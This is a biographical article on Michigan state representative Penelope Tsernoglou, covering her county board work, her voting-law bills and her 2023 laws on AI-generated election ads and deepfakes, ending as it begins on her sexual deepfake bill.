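# Penelope Tsernoglou: from Ingham County government to AI legislation in the Michigan House

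## Law, voter data and county government before 2023

Penelope Tsernoglou, a Democrat from East Lansing, the university town next to the state capital, has represented the 75th District in the Michigan House of Representatives since January 2023. Before that she worked as a defense attorney, bought a firm that sells voter lists to political campaigns, and served on the governing board of Ingham County. In the House she chaired the Elections Committee for her first two years and sponsored bills on AI in election advertising. Her later work on AI covered sexual deepfakes, federal limits on state AI law and the monitoring of workers.

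State legislatures have written much of the American law on AI, and few of their members take office with a background in the technology. Tsernoglou came to AI through election law, which she already knew from business, and has since worked on AI legislation in both the majority and the minority.

That difference matters a good deal in Michigan. The House, the lower chamber of the legislature, has 110 members, all elected every two years. They choose a Speaker, in practice the leader of the majority party, who appoints the committees and their chairs. Each new bill goes to a committee, where the chair decides whether it gets a hearing or a vote, so a party with 56 seats controls nearly everything that reaches the floor. The margin is often thin. Ballotpedia's *Penelope Tsernoglou* lists 58 Republicans and 52 Democrats in the House of 2025–26. A bill that passes the House goes through the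 same process in the 38-member Senate. If both chambers pass identical text, the governor has 14 days to sign or veto it, and two-thirds of each chamber can override a veto. A bill still unfinished when the two-year session ends dies, and its sponsor has to introduce it again.

### Law and voter lists

Tsernoglou studied psychology and sociology at the University of Michigan and earned a law degree in 2004 from Detroit College of Law, now Michigan State University's law school, according to her official State of Michigan biography, *Penelope Tsernoglou*. She then became a victims' advocate at End Violent Encounters (EVE), which Michigan House Democrats describe on her official page as Lansing's first shelter for survivors of domestic violence, stalking and sexual assault. In that job she worked in the office that handles personal protection orders, which are court orders for an abuser to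 stay away, and in the county sheriff's domestic violence unit. Later, as a court-appointed attorney in Ingham and Eaton counties, she defended adults and juveniles in criminal cases who could not afford a lawyer.

Tsernoglou entered politics through animal welfare. According to a 2017 Lansing City Pulse profile, she joined Friends of the Ingham County Animal Shelter, whose members wanted the county to stop selling shelter cats and dogs for research. They won a ban in 2004. She also took part in John Kerry's presidential campaign that year and Barack Obama's in 2008, and the Michigan Democratic Party gave her a volunteer award in 2009, as listed in The State News' *Former Ingham County Commissioner running to be East Lansing's State Rep* (2017).

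In 2010 Tsernoglou bought Practical Political Consulting from Mark Grebner, a Lansing-area consultant who had built it up over decades. By the firm's own account in Campaigns & Elections, a trade publication, Grebner began more than 50 years ago with records keyed by hand into rented mainframe computers, and Michigan campaigners still know the product as "the Grebner List". After the sale, *Lansing politico Grebner on straight ticket voting, Trump campaign*, from the local public broadcaster WKAR, still gave his title as president, a position he could hold without owning the company.

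A voter-list firm starts with the public file of registered voters, which election officials keep. It lists names, addresses and which elections each person voted in, but not how they voted. The firm corrects the file, adds data from other sources, and sells each campaign the part it needs, such as everyone in a township who usually votes in August primaries. A volunteer with that list can skip the houses where nobody votes. The same records can also be used to pressure people to vote. In *New campaign mailers add peer pressure but can they increase voter participation* (2014), Michigan Public interviewed Grebner about postcards that told people whether they had voted in an earlier election and which of their neighbors had.

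The voter data trade depends on what state law lets buyers learn about voters. Michigan voters do not register by party, so presidential primary records, which identify the party ballot each voter chose, are unusually valuable to campaigns. Practical Political Consulting sued the Michigan Department of State under the Freedom of Information Act for the 2008 primary records. The state objected that the records were personal. The dispute reached the Michigan Court of Appeals in 2010, and the state Republican Party took part as a friend of the court, according to *Election and Campaign Finance Law* by Foster Swift, the party's lawyers.

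When Tsernoglou ran for the House in 2022, she presented the business as a qualification that gave her a "unique perspective" on voting rights, according to *Line 5 Emerges As A Rift In 75th District Primary* (Krause, 2022), a report for the Lansing political news service Gongwer. This was a campaign claim, but a plausible one, because somebody who sells voter lists for twelve years learns how the state records voters and who gets to see the records. Few legislators have had a commercial reason to care about either.

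### Six years on the county board

Tsernoglou won a seat on the Ingham County Board of Commissioners the same year she bought the firm. The board's 14 members are elected by district and set the county's budget and policy. Grebner had also run the firm while serving on the board for more than three decades. Tsernoglou's district, the 8th, covered parts of East Lansing and was safely Democratic. She took 72% of the vote in 2014, according to WFMK's *Lansing election results 2014* (2014). She served three two-year terms and did not run again in 2016.

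According to Lansing City Pulse, her main concerns on the board were legal representation for the poor and funding for juvenile diversion programs, which steer young offenders away from formal court proceedings. Both follow from her work as a court-appointed attorney. The profile mentions no specific program or amount for either, and her record on two county property taxes is better documented.

Michigan counties often fund a particular service by asking voters to approve a millage, a property tax measured in mills. One mill is $1 per $1,000 of taxable value. Michigan House Democrats say Tsernoglou "spearheaded" two millages, one for trails and parks and one for a new animal shelter. County records and local news support this claim much better for the shelter than for the trails.

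Several officials helped develop the trails tax. Before the commissioners took it up, the county's Park Commission had already voted to seek half a mill, according to Lansing City Pulse's *Parks and trails millage*. Randy Schafer, a Republican commissioner, opposed it, arguing that the rural parts of the county were already subsidizing Lansing. In February 2014 the board asked its County Services Committee for a draft. Carol Koenig and Dianne Holman were the commissioners who discussed it on air in WKAR's *Ingham commissioners consider parks millage* (2014). The next month, the Ingham County Board of Commissioners' *Resolution Establishing a Trails and Parks Task Force* (2014) named a group to decide whether the county needed the tax, what it should pay for and how the ballot question should read. Koenig chaired the group, and Tsernoglou was one of its eight commissioners, alongside four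 people from the parks commission. Tsernoglou had also voted in committee to create the group, so she was involved in the measure from early on, but these records don't show that her role differed from that of the other members.

Voters approved the tax on November 4, 2014, by 55% to 45%. The board added it to the county's levies at a rate of 0.5 mill in its *Resolution to Amend the 2014 Apportionment Report and the 2015 Appropriations Resolution* (2014). The owner of a home with $100,000 of taxable value, which in Michigan means a market value of at least $200,000, paid $50 a year. The levy ran for six years and raised an estimated $3.5 million a year, according to WKAR's *Ingham County debates parks and trails funding allocation* (2016). That totals about $21 million, which is consistent with the "over $20 million" on Tsernoglou's House page.

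The task force wanted to spend the money first on repairs to the Lansing River Trail, which had 50 of the system's 84 trail sections. Kara Hope, who chaired the board by then, agreed that the trail had a strong claim but disliked the grant process because it made local governments compete for the money.

Tsernoglou was much more visible in the fight for the animal shelter. The building in Mason dated from 1971, and all its rooms shared one air supply, so infections spread easily. The proposed tax would pay for a new building and more staff. The Lansing Regional Chamber of Commerce told commissioners to reorder the budget before asking for new money, and a Lansing councilwoman, Jody Washington, wrote that the area had more pressing needs. Critics also asked why the county had not tried harder to share the work with the Capital Area Humane Society, a private shelter. The county shelter's director,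 John Dinon, doubted that the society had the room or the will to take about 3,000 more animals. The society's president, Julia Willson, disagreed and said no commissioner had talked to her. Tsernoglou then arranged to meet her, Lansing City Pulse's *Millage would raise $9.6M* reported.

The proposal nearly stalled in committee. In April 2016 the Law and Courts Committee backed it 6–1, with Tsernoglou in favor. Five days later it failed on a 3–3 tie in County Services, where she again voted yes and Koenig, who had led the trails effort, voted no. The Finance Committee approved it 4–2 the next day, with a yes vote from Rebecca Bahar-Cook, who had opposed it in County Services. On April 26 the full board adopted the county's *Resolution to Submit to the Electorate a Special Millage Question* (2016), which lists these committee votes at the end.

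Tsernoglou argued for the animal shelter tax on the radio the day before the election, in WKAR's *Ingham millage supporter cites “lots of problems” with existing animal shelter* (2016). (WKAR gave her time on the board as four years, but The State News gives six, which matches her three terms.) Voters approved the tax on August 2, 2016. The board's *Resolution to Proceed with Plans* (2016) records the result but not the vote count. The rate was 0.24 mill for six years, or $24 a year on $100,000 of taxable value. A homeowner with that taxable value paid $74 a year while both taxes applied.

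The levy was meant to raise about $1.6 million a year. Some coverage gave the price of the shelter as $9.6 million, which is roughly the levy's six-year total, including operating money. The building cost $7.1 million, of which the millage would cover $6.8 million and a nonprofit would raise the rest, according to Lansing City Pulse's *Groundbreaking expected in May for Ingham Co.’s new animal shelter*. The tax also paid for 11 staff members. The shelter opened after Tsernoglou had left the board. In August 2022 the county asked voters for a replacement levy at a slightly lower rate, 0.20 mill for eight years, according to WKAR's *Voters to decide on a millage* (2022). The State News' *Michigan Primary* (2022) reported nearly 42,000 votes for it and almost 14,000 against, a margin of about three to one and a fair sign that the service had become popular.

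The House page is largely accurate about the shelter. Tsernoglou backed the tax at each recorded committee vote, dealt with its critics and spoke for it in public. Lansing City Pulse went further in 2017 and called her "responsible" for the tax, which gives her too much credit because many other commissioners also had to vote for it.

### Two campaigns for the House

Tsernoglou first ran for the House in 2018, in what was then the 69th District. Term limits prevented Sam Singh, the Democrat who held the seat, from running again. Tsernoglou promised to use her legal experience for criminal justice reform, and Grebner and Andy Schor, then Lansing's state representative, endorsed her. Her opponents in the Democratic primary were Julie Brixie, the treasurer of Meridian Township and a former environmental chemist, and Teri Banas, a sitting county commissioner.

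Brixie won the primary on August 7, 2018, by 1,700 votes out of 15,651, taking 47.5% to Tsernoglou's 36.6% and Banas's 15.9%. The primary effectively decides the seat in a district like this, and Brixie won the November election with 71.6%. Mark Meadows, then mayor of East Lansing, supported Brixie and served as her campaign treasurer. He had benefited from Grebner's lists, according to East Lansing Info's profile *Mark Grebner*, which describes the firm as helping friends and opponents alike.

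Redistricting gave Tsernoglou another chance in 2022. The new map moved Brixie into a different district and created an open 75th District, made up of East Lansing, northern Meridian Township and parts of Clinton and Shiawassee counties. Brixie and Meadows both endorsed Emily Stivers, a county commissioner from Haslett. The third Democratic candidate was Don Keskey, an East Lansing attorney who had spent 25 years as an assistant attorney general.

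Krause found that the three differed little on policy except over Line 5, an oil pipeline that the Canadian company Enbridge runs along the lakebed at the Straits of Mackinac. Supporters of a shutdown feared a spill in the Great Lakes, and opponents worried about energy supplies, especially in the Upper Peninsula. Tsernoglou was "100% on the side of shutting down Line 5" and thought green energy would bring jobs. Stivers also wanted the pipeline closed, but only after other energy sources were ready. Keskey opposed a shutdown and favored building a tunnel around the pipe to guard against damage.

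Tsernoglou listed her legislative priorities as voting rights, gun safety, reproductive freedom, public education, health care and environmental protection, and conceded that it sounded like a lot. The list did not include AI, but voting rights came first, and she later took up AI through election law. In June 2022 a Democrat running for the House could still expect to serve in the minority, and Stivers argued that she knew more about issues on which a Democrat could get results "even without a Democratic majority".

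Tsernoglou had the backing of 18 current and former county commissioners, four of them Republicans, compared with five for Stivers. By the candidates' own counts, she had knocked on about 7,000 doors to Stivers's 7,500 and sent seven mailings to Stivers's three. Her campaign received $125,627 in contributions, up from $53,788 in 2018, according to Ballotpedia. On August 2, the same day the shelter tax came up for replacement, she won the primary with 53.9% to 39.4% for Stivers and 6.7% for Keskey. In November she beat the Republican, Chris Stewart, by 60.0% to 40.0%, or 26,106 votes to 17,406.

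## Chairing the House Elections Committee, 2023 and 2024

The election that sent Tsernoglou to the House also gave Democrats simultaneous control of the governorship and both legislative chambers for the first time in 40 years. They held 56 House seats, the smallest possible majority. Members took the oath on January 11, 2023, and by January 13 Tsernoglou was chair of the Elections Committee, according to Michigan House Democrats' *Tsernoglou Named Chair of House Elections Committee* (2023).

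Tsernoglou was a newcomer, but term limits had left House Democrats with few veterans, and after 12 years in the minority they had no sitting chairs to keep on. She also knew the subject from her voter-list firm.

As chair, Tsernoglou controlled the committee's agenda, and her own bills moved quickly. The House passed one on early voting eight days after its introduction and a much larger one on voter registration after 20 days. But she had no control over the Senate, and with 56 Democrats in the House, losing one Democratic vote could defeat any bill that Republicans opposed.

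Tsernoglou said she would implement the 2022 voting-rights amendment, get local clerks the resources they needed, and make voting easier for students, the elderly and rural residents. She also sat on the Criminal Justice and Judiciary committees, both related to her earlier work as a defense attorney, and on the housing subcommittee of the Economic Development and Small Business Committee.

### Carrying out Proposal 2

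In November 2022, Michigan voters approved Proposal 2, a state constitutional amendment that expanded early and absentee voting. The legislature then had to write the procedures. Governor Gretchen Whitmer signed eight bills for this purpose on July 18, 2023. *Gov. Whitmer Signs Bipartisan Legislation Expanding Voting Rights* (Michigan Governor's Office, 2023) lists their sponsors and contents.

The most visible change for voters was Senate Bill 367, by Senator Jeremy Moss, which requires at least nine days of early voting before every statewide and federal election. Representative Matt Koleszar's House Bill 4697 requires at least one ballot drop box in every city and township. Under Representative Erin Byrnes's House Bill 4699, a voter can fill out one application and receive an absentee ballot for every later election. The Senate bills also covered ballot tracking, prepaid postage, the correction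 of clerical errors and the kinds of photo ID voters can show.

Tsernoglou sponsored two of the eight, both concerned with administration. House Bill 4696 makes it a felony, with a maximum of five years in prison, to disclose results from an early voting site before Election Day. Nine days of voting create nine days in which partial results could leak, so the early voting law needed something of this kind. House Bill 4702 raised the maximum size of a precinct from 2,999 active registered voters to 5,000, which saves local governments money because they have fewer precincts to run. It passed the House 62–47, according to Plural Policy (2023), and the Senate 31–6, according to LegiScan's *Votes* (2023). At least six House Republicans must have voted for it. (In November the legislature lowered the limit again, to 4,999.)

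Her follow-up bill on early voting, House Bill 4695, faced more opposition. It adjusted the rules for inspectors at early voting sites and for ballot-counting machines. MichiganVotes' *2023 House Bill 4695 / Public Act 259* (2023) records votes of 56–53 in the House and 21–16 in the Senate, and a final 56–51 vote when the House accepted the Senate's changes. The bill became law that November.

The League of Women Voters of Michigan's *Election Bills Passed in the Michigan Legislature and Signed by the Governor* (2023) lists 40 election laws from that year. Tsernoglou sponsored at least six of them, including two on AI and deepfakes in elections, which Whitmer signed on November 30 along with many other election bills.

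### Automatic voter registration

The most ambitious of the six was House Bill 4983, which changed how the state registers voters. Michigan voters had added automatic registration to the state constitution in 2018, and the Department of State, which runs both elections and driver's licensing, began it the next year.

Under that system, a person applying for a driver's license or state ID, or changing the address on one, indicated on the form that they were a U.S. citizen and could use the same form to decline registration. Unless they declined, the department added them to the Qualified Voter File, the statewide database of registered voters, and forwarded their name to the city or township clerk, who registered them.

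Under House Bill 4983, eligible people who have shown proof of citizenship no longer choose during the transaction whether to register to vote. The department adds them to the file, the local clerk registers them, and they then receive a letter at home with a prepaid form for declining. They stay registered if they don't respond. If they return the form, they are treated as never having registered, unless they have already voted, in which case the department must ask what they want. If the post office returns the letter as undeliverable, the clerk sends another notice to check the address.

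People who say they are citizens but haven't shown proof still get the choice on the application itself. The department may not register anyone who presents documents showing they are not a citizen. The Michigan Legislature's *Michigan Election Law* also gives a presumed defense to an ineligible person who votes after the state registers them by mistake, but not to one who lied to get registered.

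Election officials call the old system a "front-end" opt-out and the new one a "back-end" opt-out. The difference matters because most people keep the default. In Colorado, far fewer people decline under the back-end system, according to data reported in *Michigan Law Is First to Automatically Register People to Vote* (Burness, 2023), in the magazine Bolts.

The bill also covers people who rarely visit a licensing office. It lets the department enlist other state agencies that already collect proof of eligibility, and it allows Native American tribes to submit their members' information. It requires the state health department to forward the details of eligible Medicaid applicants, but only to the extent federal law allows. Federal officials had held up similar plans in other states for years, and in November 2023 they told Bolts they were still reviewing the issue.

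Registering voters through prisons needed no such approval. Michigan residents regain the right to vote as soon as they leave prison, and at least 8,000 people leave the state's prisons each year. The law was the first in the country to require a state to register them on release. This is the clearest link between Tsernoglou's election bills and her years as a court-appointed attorney. Erica Peresman of Promote the Vote, a Michigan voting-rights group, told Burness that many former prisoners avoid registration drives because they fear breaking the law. Percy Glover, a former prisoner who founded a voting nonprofit, welcomed the bill but doubted that turnout would rise much unless people also had jobs and housing. Tsernoglou also wanted House Bill 4534, which would have required prison officials to explain voting rights to people being released. Neither chamber passed it in 2023.

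Three companion bills, by Representatives Phil Skaggs, Emily Dievendorf and Jimmie Wilson, adjusted the license and ID applications to match. The committee approved the package 6–2. House Bill 4983 then passed the House 56–52 and the Senate 24–14, and the House accepted the Senate's version 56–53, according to Plural Policy's *HB 4983* (2023). Democrats had only 20 senators, so at least four Republican senators voted yes.

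Whitmer signed the package on November 30, 2023, and it took effect on June 30, 2025, but the Michigan Department of State did not start sending the opt-out letters until June 1, 2026, almost a year later, according to its *MDOS announces changes to automatic voter registration process* (2026). That announcement covered transactions at the department's own branch offices, not prisons or Medicaid applications.

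### Pre-registration and the arguments over access

House Bill 4569, by Representative Betsy Coffia, lets people pre-register to vote from age 16. Michigan already allowed registration at 17½, and pre-registered teenagers now move onto the voter rolls automatically at that age. They can vote in the first election held on or after their 18th birthday. Tsernoglou co-sponsored the bill, which was tie-barred with her registration bill, meaning neither could take effect unless both became law. The House passed Coffia's bill 56–52, the Senate passed it 20–18, and the House approved the final version 56–53. Whitmer signed it with the registration package. Davidson (2023) noted in *Michigan lawmakers close out year with new election reforms* that similar bills had failed for years in Republican-led legislatures.

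Jay DeBoyer, a Republican on the Elections Committee, objected to this bill and the Democrats' other new election proposals. He argued that lawmakers should address concerns from recent elections before adding measures that would "further water down our process". He also raised logistics and cost, noting that Colorado spent $600,000 to set up pre-registration in 2013. In Votebeat's *Bill in Michigan House would let 16-year-olds kick-start their voter registration early*, clerks and researchers replied that Michigan already had a working system for 17½-year-olds and would pay nothing extra to lower the age.

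That reply was too optimistic. The nonpartisan House Fiscal Agency's *Allow Voter Preregistration at Sixteen* (2023) estimated that yearly postcards to eligible teenagers would cost about $64,000, and expected further costs for outreach and schools that it could not yet estimate. The agency's *Automatic Voter Registration Procedures* (2023) expected new programming and possibly new staff, and noted that an average state IT project costs about $300,000. DeBoyer was right that the changes would cost money, but the known amounts were small for a state government.

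The clerks' practical case was stronger. Canton Township's clerk, Michael Siegrist, said 16 was a good age because teenagers are at the licensing office with their documents then and might not return until they are 21. Marie Wicks, the interim clerk in East Lansing, expected the bill to save a lot of time at Michigan State University, where students had waited for hours in November 2022, partly because so many registered on the spot. The state associations of county and municipal clerks supported the bill. Heritage Action for America, a conservative advocacy group, and Pure Integrity for Michigan Elections opposed it.

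Joshua Douglas, a law professor who advises a group that wants to lower the voting age, said evidence from other states showed higher turnout among young people. Young voters tend to favor Democrats, so both parties also had an electoral interest in the outcome.

Republican Representative Ann Bollin proposed a compromise on the last day of debate. Her amendment would have required teenagers whom the state had pre-registered automatically to cast their first ballot in person, at a polling place, an early voting site or a clerk's office. The House rejected it on a voice vote, according to MichiganVotes' *2023 House Bill 4569 / Public Act 258* (2023).

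### Election workers and guns at polling places

In February 2023 Tsernoglou introduced an election safety package with Representatives Stephanie Young and Kara Hope, a former chair of the Ingham County board. Hope's House Bill 4129 made it a crime to intimidate election officials or stop them from doing their work. She said threats had already driven many poll workers to quit. Senator Dayna Polehanki's Senate Bill 505 added the sentencing rules, with a maximum of five years for a felony. Polehanki cited 13 places in Michigan where people had allegedly intimidated clerks into giving them access to voting equipment after the 2020 election. Both bills became law on November 30, according to the Michigan Governor's Office's *Governor Whitmer Signs Historic Election Bills Package* (2023).

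The other half of the package took much longer. It would ban firearms at polling places, early voting sites, drop boxes and the places where officials count absentee ballots. The ban was not among the 40 election laws of 2023. The House passed it on November 13, 2024, after that year's presidential election, according to Michigan House Democrats' *Rep. Tsernoglou's News*. The Senate then had only a few weeks to act before the session ended.

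### PFAS, animals and domestic violence

Tsernoglou had less success outside election law. In April 2024 she and Abraham Aiyash, the majority floor leader, announced two bills to phase out PFAS in a wide range of products. PFAS are synthetic chemicals that resist water and oil and break down very slowly. The bills did not become law, and she proposed a new package on PFAS in 2026.

Tsernoglou also introduced bills on animal welfare, the interest that had first brought her into politics. One would have phased out the sale of dogs, cats and rabbits in pet stores, to cut off a market for large commercial breeders. Others would have protected dog owners from rules against particular breeds and made it easier for local agencies to rescue animals left outside in harsh weather. None of these passed, and she reintroduced several after 2024. In June 2024, the House approved a separate package of seven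 bills to increase penalties for animal cruelty.

Tsernoglou introduced House Bill 6013 in October 2024, drawing on her animal work and her time as an advocate for domestic violence survivors. Michigan reimburses some relocation costs for crime victims who have to move for their safety. The bill would have added short-term pet boarding and pet deposits to the covered costs, because some people stay with an abuser rather than leave an animal behind. It came too late in the session to advance far, and she introduced it again in 2025.

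Tsernoglou also continued to support trails, as she had in county government. In May 2023 the House passed a bill that included $300,000 to extend the Northern Tier Trail, which she praised as one of the capital area's assets.

### The 2024 election

Tsernoglou had no opponent in the August 2024 primary. On November 5 she beat the Republican, Frank Lambert, by 59.1% to 40.9%, or 31,024 votes to 21,457, according to Ballotpedia. Her share of the vote was about a point lower than in 2022, and she raised less money than she had then ($95,419). Democrats lost four seats elsewhere and lost control of the House. Republicans made Matt Hall Speaker in January 2025 and took over the committee chairs, including hers.

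## Laws on AI in election advertising and sexual deepfakes, 2023 to 2025

Tsernoglou's first bills on AI came in 2023, the same year as the voting laws, while she chaired the Elections Committee. On October 12, she introduced House Bills 5141 to 5145 with fellow Democrats Ranjeev Puri and Noah Arbit and Matthew Bierlein, a Republican from Vassar. The bills dealt with AI in political advertising and with deepfakes, which are images, recordings or videos made or altered by technical means to show people saying or doing things they did not.

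She cited the coming presidential election and wanted AI-generated ads labeled by then "so that voters are not misled by fake or digitally altered content", according to Michigan House Democrats' *Bipartisan legislation strengthens regulations on election advertisements* (2023). The sponsors also cited a warning from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, that 2024 would be the first national campaign in which ordinary users could imitate anyone's voice or produce a photorealistic image of almost anything.

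Bridge Michigan's *Michigan targets deepfakes* reported that Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign had already shared AI-generated images of Donald Trump hugging Anthony Fauci, and that a super PAC backing him had run a television ad with an AI imitation of Trump's voice.

### From five bills to four laws

The Elections Committee held its hearing on October 17, five days after the bills appeared. Tsernoglou played a fake recording of President Biden praising her legislation, which she said a friend had made with an AI tool in about three minutes. Voters Not Politicians, an election reform group, had made a parody ad in which former Michigan governors cheered for Ohio State football. Erin Schor of the Department of State compared the proposed labels to the "paid for by" lines voters already see, according to States Newsroom's *Lawmakers push forward on package addressing deepfakes in political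 ads* (2023).

The committee approved the bills 6–0. Its two Republicans, Rachelle Smit and Jay DeBoyer, declined to vote, and Smit asked for more time and more expert testimony. Some Democrats also had concerns. Jamie Churches, a former teacher, feared that young people trying to go viral would not understand the legal risk, and Dylan Wegela wanted a clear line between political operatives and an "uncle Bob" making a fake at home. At that stage, the bills also covered private citizens, who faced a $250 fine the first time they distributed unlabeled AI material about an election and possible jail after that. Tsernoglou called the fine a warning and invited amendments, but she wanted the laws in force before the 2024 campaign.

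On November 1 the House passed Tsernoglou's House Bill 5141, on labels for AI ads, by 59–51, and her House Bill 5144, on deepfakes close to an election, by 60–50. Bierlein's House Bill 5143, which defined AI, passed by 63–47. Representative Joseph Aragona, a Republican, took his name off House Bill 5141 that day, according to LegiScan's *MI HB5141* (2023).

The Senate then weakened the labeling bill. The House version had made a missing label a misdemeanor and a third offense a felony. The Senate replaced both penalties with civil fines and dropped the rule for people outside campaigns, Davidson (2023) reported in *Poll worker protections, AI rules for political ads bills passed*. This made Puri's House Bill 5142 unnecessary, because its only purpose was to add sentencing guidelines for the felony. It had passed the House 59–51 and went no further than a Senate committee, according to Open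 States' *HB 5142* (2023). Arbit's House Bill 5145 survived because it added sentencing guidelines for the felony that remained in the deepfake bill.

On November 9 the Senate passed the remaining four bills 20–16. LegiScan's *Roll Call* (2023) shows that no Republican voted for House Bill 5144. The House accepted the Senate's changes the same day, by 60–46 on the labeling bill and 61–45 on the deepfake bill. Whitmer signed the package on November 30, and Tsernoglou's two bills took effect on February 13, 2024. Supporters called the package bipartisan, though its sponsorship was more bipartisan than its votes. Public Citizen's *Michigan Becomes Fifth State to Regulate A.I. in Elections* lists Texas, Minnesota, California and Washington as the four earlier states. Public Citizen, a national consumer advocacy group, had testified for the bills.

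### Labels on AI advertising

House Bill 5141 became the Michigan Legislature's *Act No. 263, Public Acts of 2023* (2023), usually cited as Public Act 263. It applies to any "qualified political advertisement", meaning a paid ad about a candidate, election or ballot question in Michigan that contains images, audio or video made wholly or substantially with AI. Whoever creates or first distributes the ad must state that AI generated it. In a video with sound, the statement must appear on screen for at least four seconds and be audible for at least three. The requirement applies all year, even to ads that aren't false or misleading.

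The House-passed version covered ads by or for candidates and committees, and had a separate rule for everyone else's material. The final act covers paid ads from any source but not unpaid posts, which largely settled Wegela's concern about uncle Bob.

A first violation carries a civil fine of up to $250, and each later one up to $1,000. Each unlabeled ad is a separate violation, so ten could cost up to $9,250, which is not much of a deterrent for a well-funded campaign. But for automated phone calls, the act puts the AI labeling requirement in an older section of campaign finance law, under which a knowing violation is still a misdemeanor punishable by up to 93 days in jail.

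Satire and parody are exempt. So are broadcasters paid to air an ad, news programs that make clear the material is not accurate, and websites and newspapers that tell advertisers in writing that a label is required. Senator Mallory McMorrow, a Democrat, added an exemption for businesses regulated by the Michigan Public Service Commission or the Federal Communications Commission, according to The Livingston Post's *AI use disclaimers for election ads passes in Senate*.

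### Deepfakes within 90 days of an election

House Bill 5144, now the Michigan Legislature's *Act No. 265, Public Acts of 2023* (2023), is a criminal law, and its tests are much harder to meet. It concerns "materially deceptive media": an image, recording or video, produced by AI, that falsely shows a person saying or doing something and that a reasonable viewer or listener would believe. Distributing it, or agreeing with someone else to distribute it, is illegal if four conditions all hold:

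- The distributor knows that it misrepresents the person shown.
- The distribution takes place within 90 days before an election.
- The distributor intends to harm a candidate's reputation or chances, and is reasonably likely to succeed.
- The distributor intends to change how people vote by making them believe the fake, and is reasonably likely to succeed in that too.

The distribution is legal if the media carries a disclaimer telling the audience that someone has manipulated it and that the speech or conduct did not occur. In a video, the disclaimer must stay on screen throughout, in letters at least as large as most of the other text. If the maker altered existing footage, the video must also include directions to the original.

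The House-passed bill was broader than the act in two ways, according to the House Fiscal Agency's *Regulate Use of Artificial Intelligence for Political Campaigns* (2023). It covered fakes made by any technical means, while the act covers only those made with AI, so a deceptive splice made by hand in editing software seems to fall outside the act. The bill also would have let a plaintiff win an injunction by proving that the distributor recklessly disregarded the truth, whereas the act requires proof of actual knowledge.

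Suppose that 60 days before an election, a consultant posts an AI-generated video of the opposing candidate promising to close the local hospital. He knows she never said it. He hopes voters will believe it and turn against her, and the video is convincing enough to work.

Distributing the video without a disclaimer is a misdemeanor, punishable by up to 90 days in jail, a $500 fine, or both. A second offense within five years of a conviction is a felony, punishable by up to five years in prison, a $1,000 fine, or both. The candidate, the attorney general, or an organization representing voters who are likely to be deceived can also sue for a permanent injunction. They would have to show by clear and convincing evidence, a stricter standard than in most civil cases, that the person who distributed the video knew it was false. They may not ask for a preliminary injunction, a court order that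 applies while the case is pending, so the video could stay up until after the election.

The same video is legal under the 90-day rule, however false or damaging, if the full disclaimer stays on screen throughout. If the consultant paid to run it as an ad, he would also need the AI label required by Public Act 263. Using one label in place of the other is risky, because "generated by AI" does not tell viewers that the candidate never made the promise. If he had posted the video 100 days before the election, only the AI label requirement could have applied, and only if the video was a paid ad. A voter who shares the video believing it is real commits no offense, regardless of when they share it.

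### Free speech and the problem of timing

Smit argued on the House floor that the bills were open to abuse and violated the state and federal constitutions. Tsernoglou replied that Michigan already required disclaimers on fundraising emails, mailers and yard signs. She said anyone who wanted to fake an opponent's words could still do so if they followed the guidelines: "go on and be sleazy, no one is stopping you" (Davidson, 2023, *Michigan House advances protections for poll workers*).

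Her comparison works well for the AI label, which is similar to a "paid for by" line and carries a modest fine. It is weaker for the 90-day rule, which requires a disclaimer that covers part of the picture for the whole video, and leaving it out can lead to jail. The better defense of that rule is that the offense is narrow, since a prosecutor has to prove a knowing falsehood and an intent to deceive voters, which excludes honest mistakes and most jokes.

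Some other states go further than Michigan. Minnesota and Texas ban political deepfakes for a set period before an election, and Maryland bans them all year, according to Axios' *Michigan confronts AI election deepfakes* (2026). The House Fiscal Agency listed the period as 90 days in Minnesota and 30 in Texas, and described a 2019 California law that covered the last 60 days. Michigan allows deepfakes that carry the required disclaimer, so its law restricts less speech than a ban and should be easier to defend in court.

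DeBoyer said he was not against the legislation, but he worried that a candidate could get a judge to take down a true video and that the election would be over before the courts resolved the dispute. Tsernoglou answered that, as in any other case, whoever sued would have to prove their claim with witnesses and evidence, here by showing that the material was fake, according to Michigan Public's *House Elections Committee advances AI election bills* (2023).

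The bill dealt with timing, which that answer did not. The House-passed version already barred preliminary injunctions, according to the Michigan Legislature's *Materially Deceptive Media*, so a judge can't order a video removed under this law before the plaintiff has proved the case. Legislators chose to protect true speech, even though this means victims of actual fakes can't get a quick order either.

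### Enforcement since 2024

The laws have produced few known cases. Department of State officials told Bridge Michigan that, by July 2026, they had received one campaign finance complaint alleging an undisclosed use of AI in an ad. The ads of 2026 suggest that campaigns were not complying, despite the lack of complaints. Goldin (2026), in *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms*, reported for the Associated Press that state laws had not stopped campaigns from running AI ads without disclosure.

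A supporter of Bridget Brink, a Democrat running for Congress, filed a complaint that may be the one the department counted. The supporter accused an outside group, Michigan Values PAC, of using AI in an ad to alter footage of Trump so that he appeared to hold a portfolio with Brink's picture on it. The ad was on broadcast television by June 23, 2026, according to States Newsroom's *Brink attacks Maasdam after supporter files complaint over alleged AI use*.

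The drafting of Public Act 263 poses a problem for the complaint. The act is part of the Michigan Campaign Finance Act, whose definition of "candidate" leaves out people running for federal office, so the department says the labeling rule might not apply to them. The rule arguably does apply, because legislators meant to include federal candidates and the act refers to federal office. The 90-day rule is in a different statute, the Michigan Election Law, and expressly covers federal elections.

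That rule came up before a special primary for the state Senate on February 3, 2026. Tunney, a candidate, said deepfake videos had targeted his campaign and that the State Police were investigating. The attorney general's office told Michigan News Source that it was not conducting its own investigation at the time.

Parody is also difficult to regulate. AI clips mocking candidates spread widely in 2026. *Questions over AI campaign parodies rise as regulations struggle to control it* (Jackson, 2026) cites a viral Los Angeles ad that cast a mayoral candidate as Batman. The 90-day rule would not apply to that ad because nobody would mistake it for real footage, and Public Act 263 explicitly exempts parody. A realistic clip whose maker calls it a joke is much harder to classify, and the act does not define satire or parody.

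Ilana Beller of Public Citizen still considers Michigan's law "really strong" compared with those of other states. That is a fair assessment of the law as written, but so far there is little evidence that campaigns fear it.

### The sexual deepfake laws

On March 13, 2024, a month after the election laws took effect, Tsernoglou introduced House Bill 5569 on sexual deepfakes. It would make it a crime to create or spread realistic sexual fakes of people without their consent, and would let victims sue. Bierlein sponsored the companion bill, House Bill 5570, which contained the sentencing guidelines. Public Citizen's *Michigan Legislature Introduces Bill to Regulate Intimate A.I. Deepfakes* said that most victims were women and children and cited an FBI warning about "sextortion", in which criminals use such images for blackmail.

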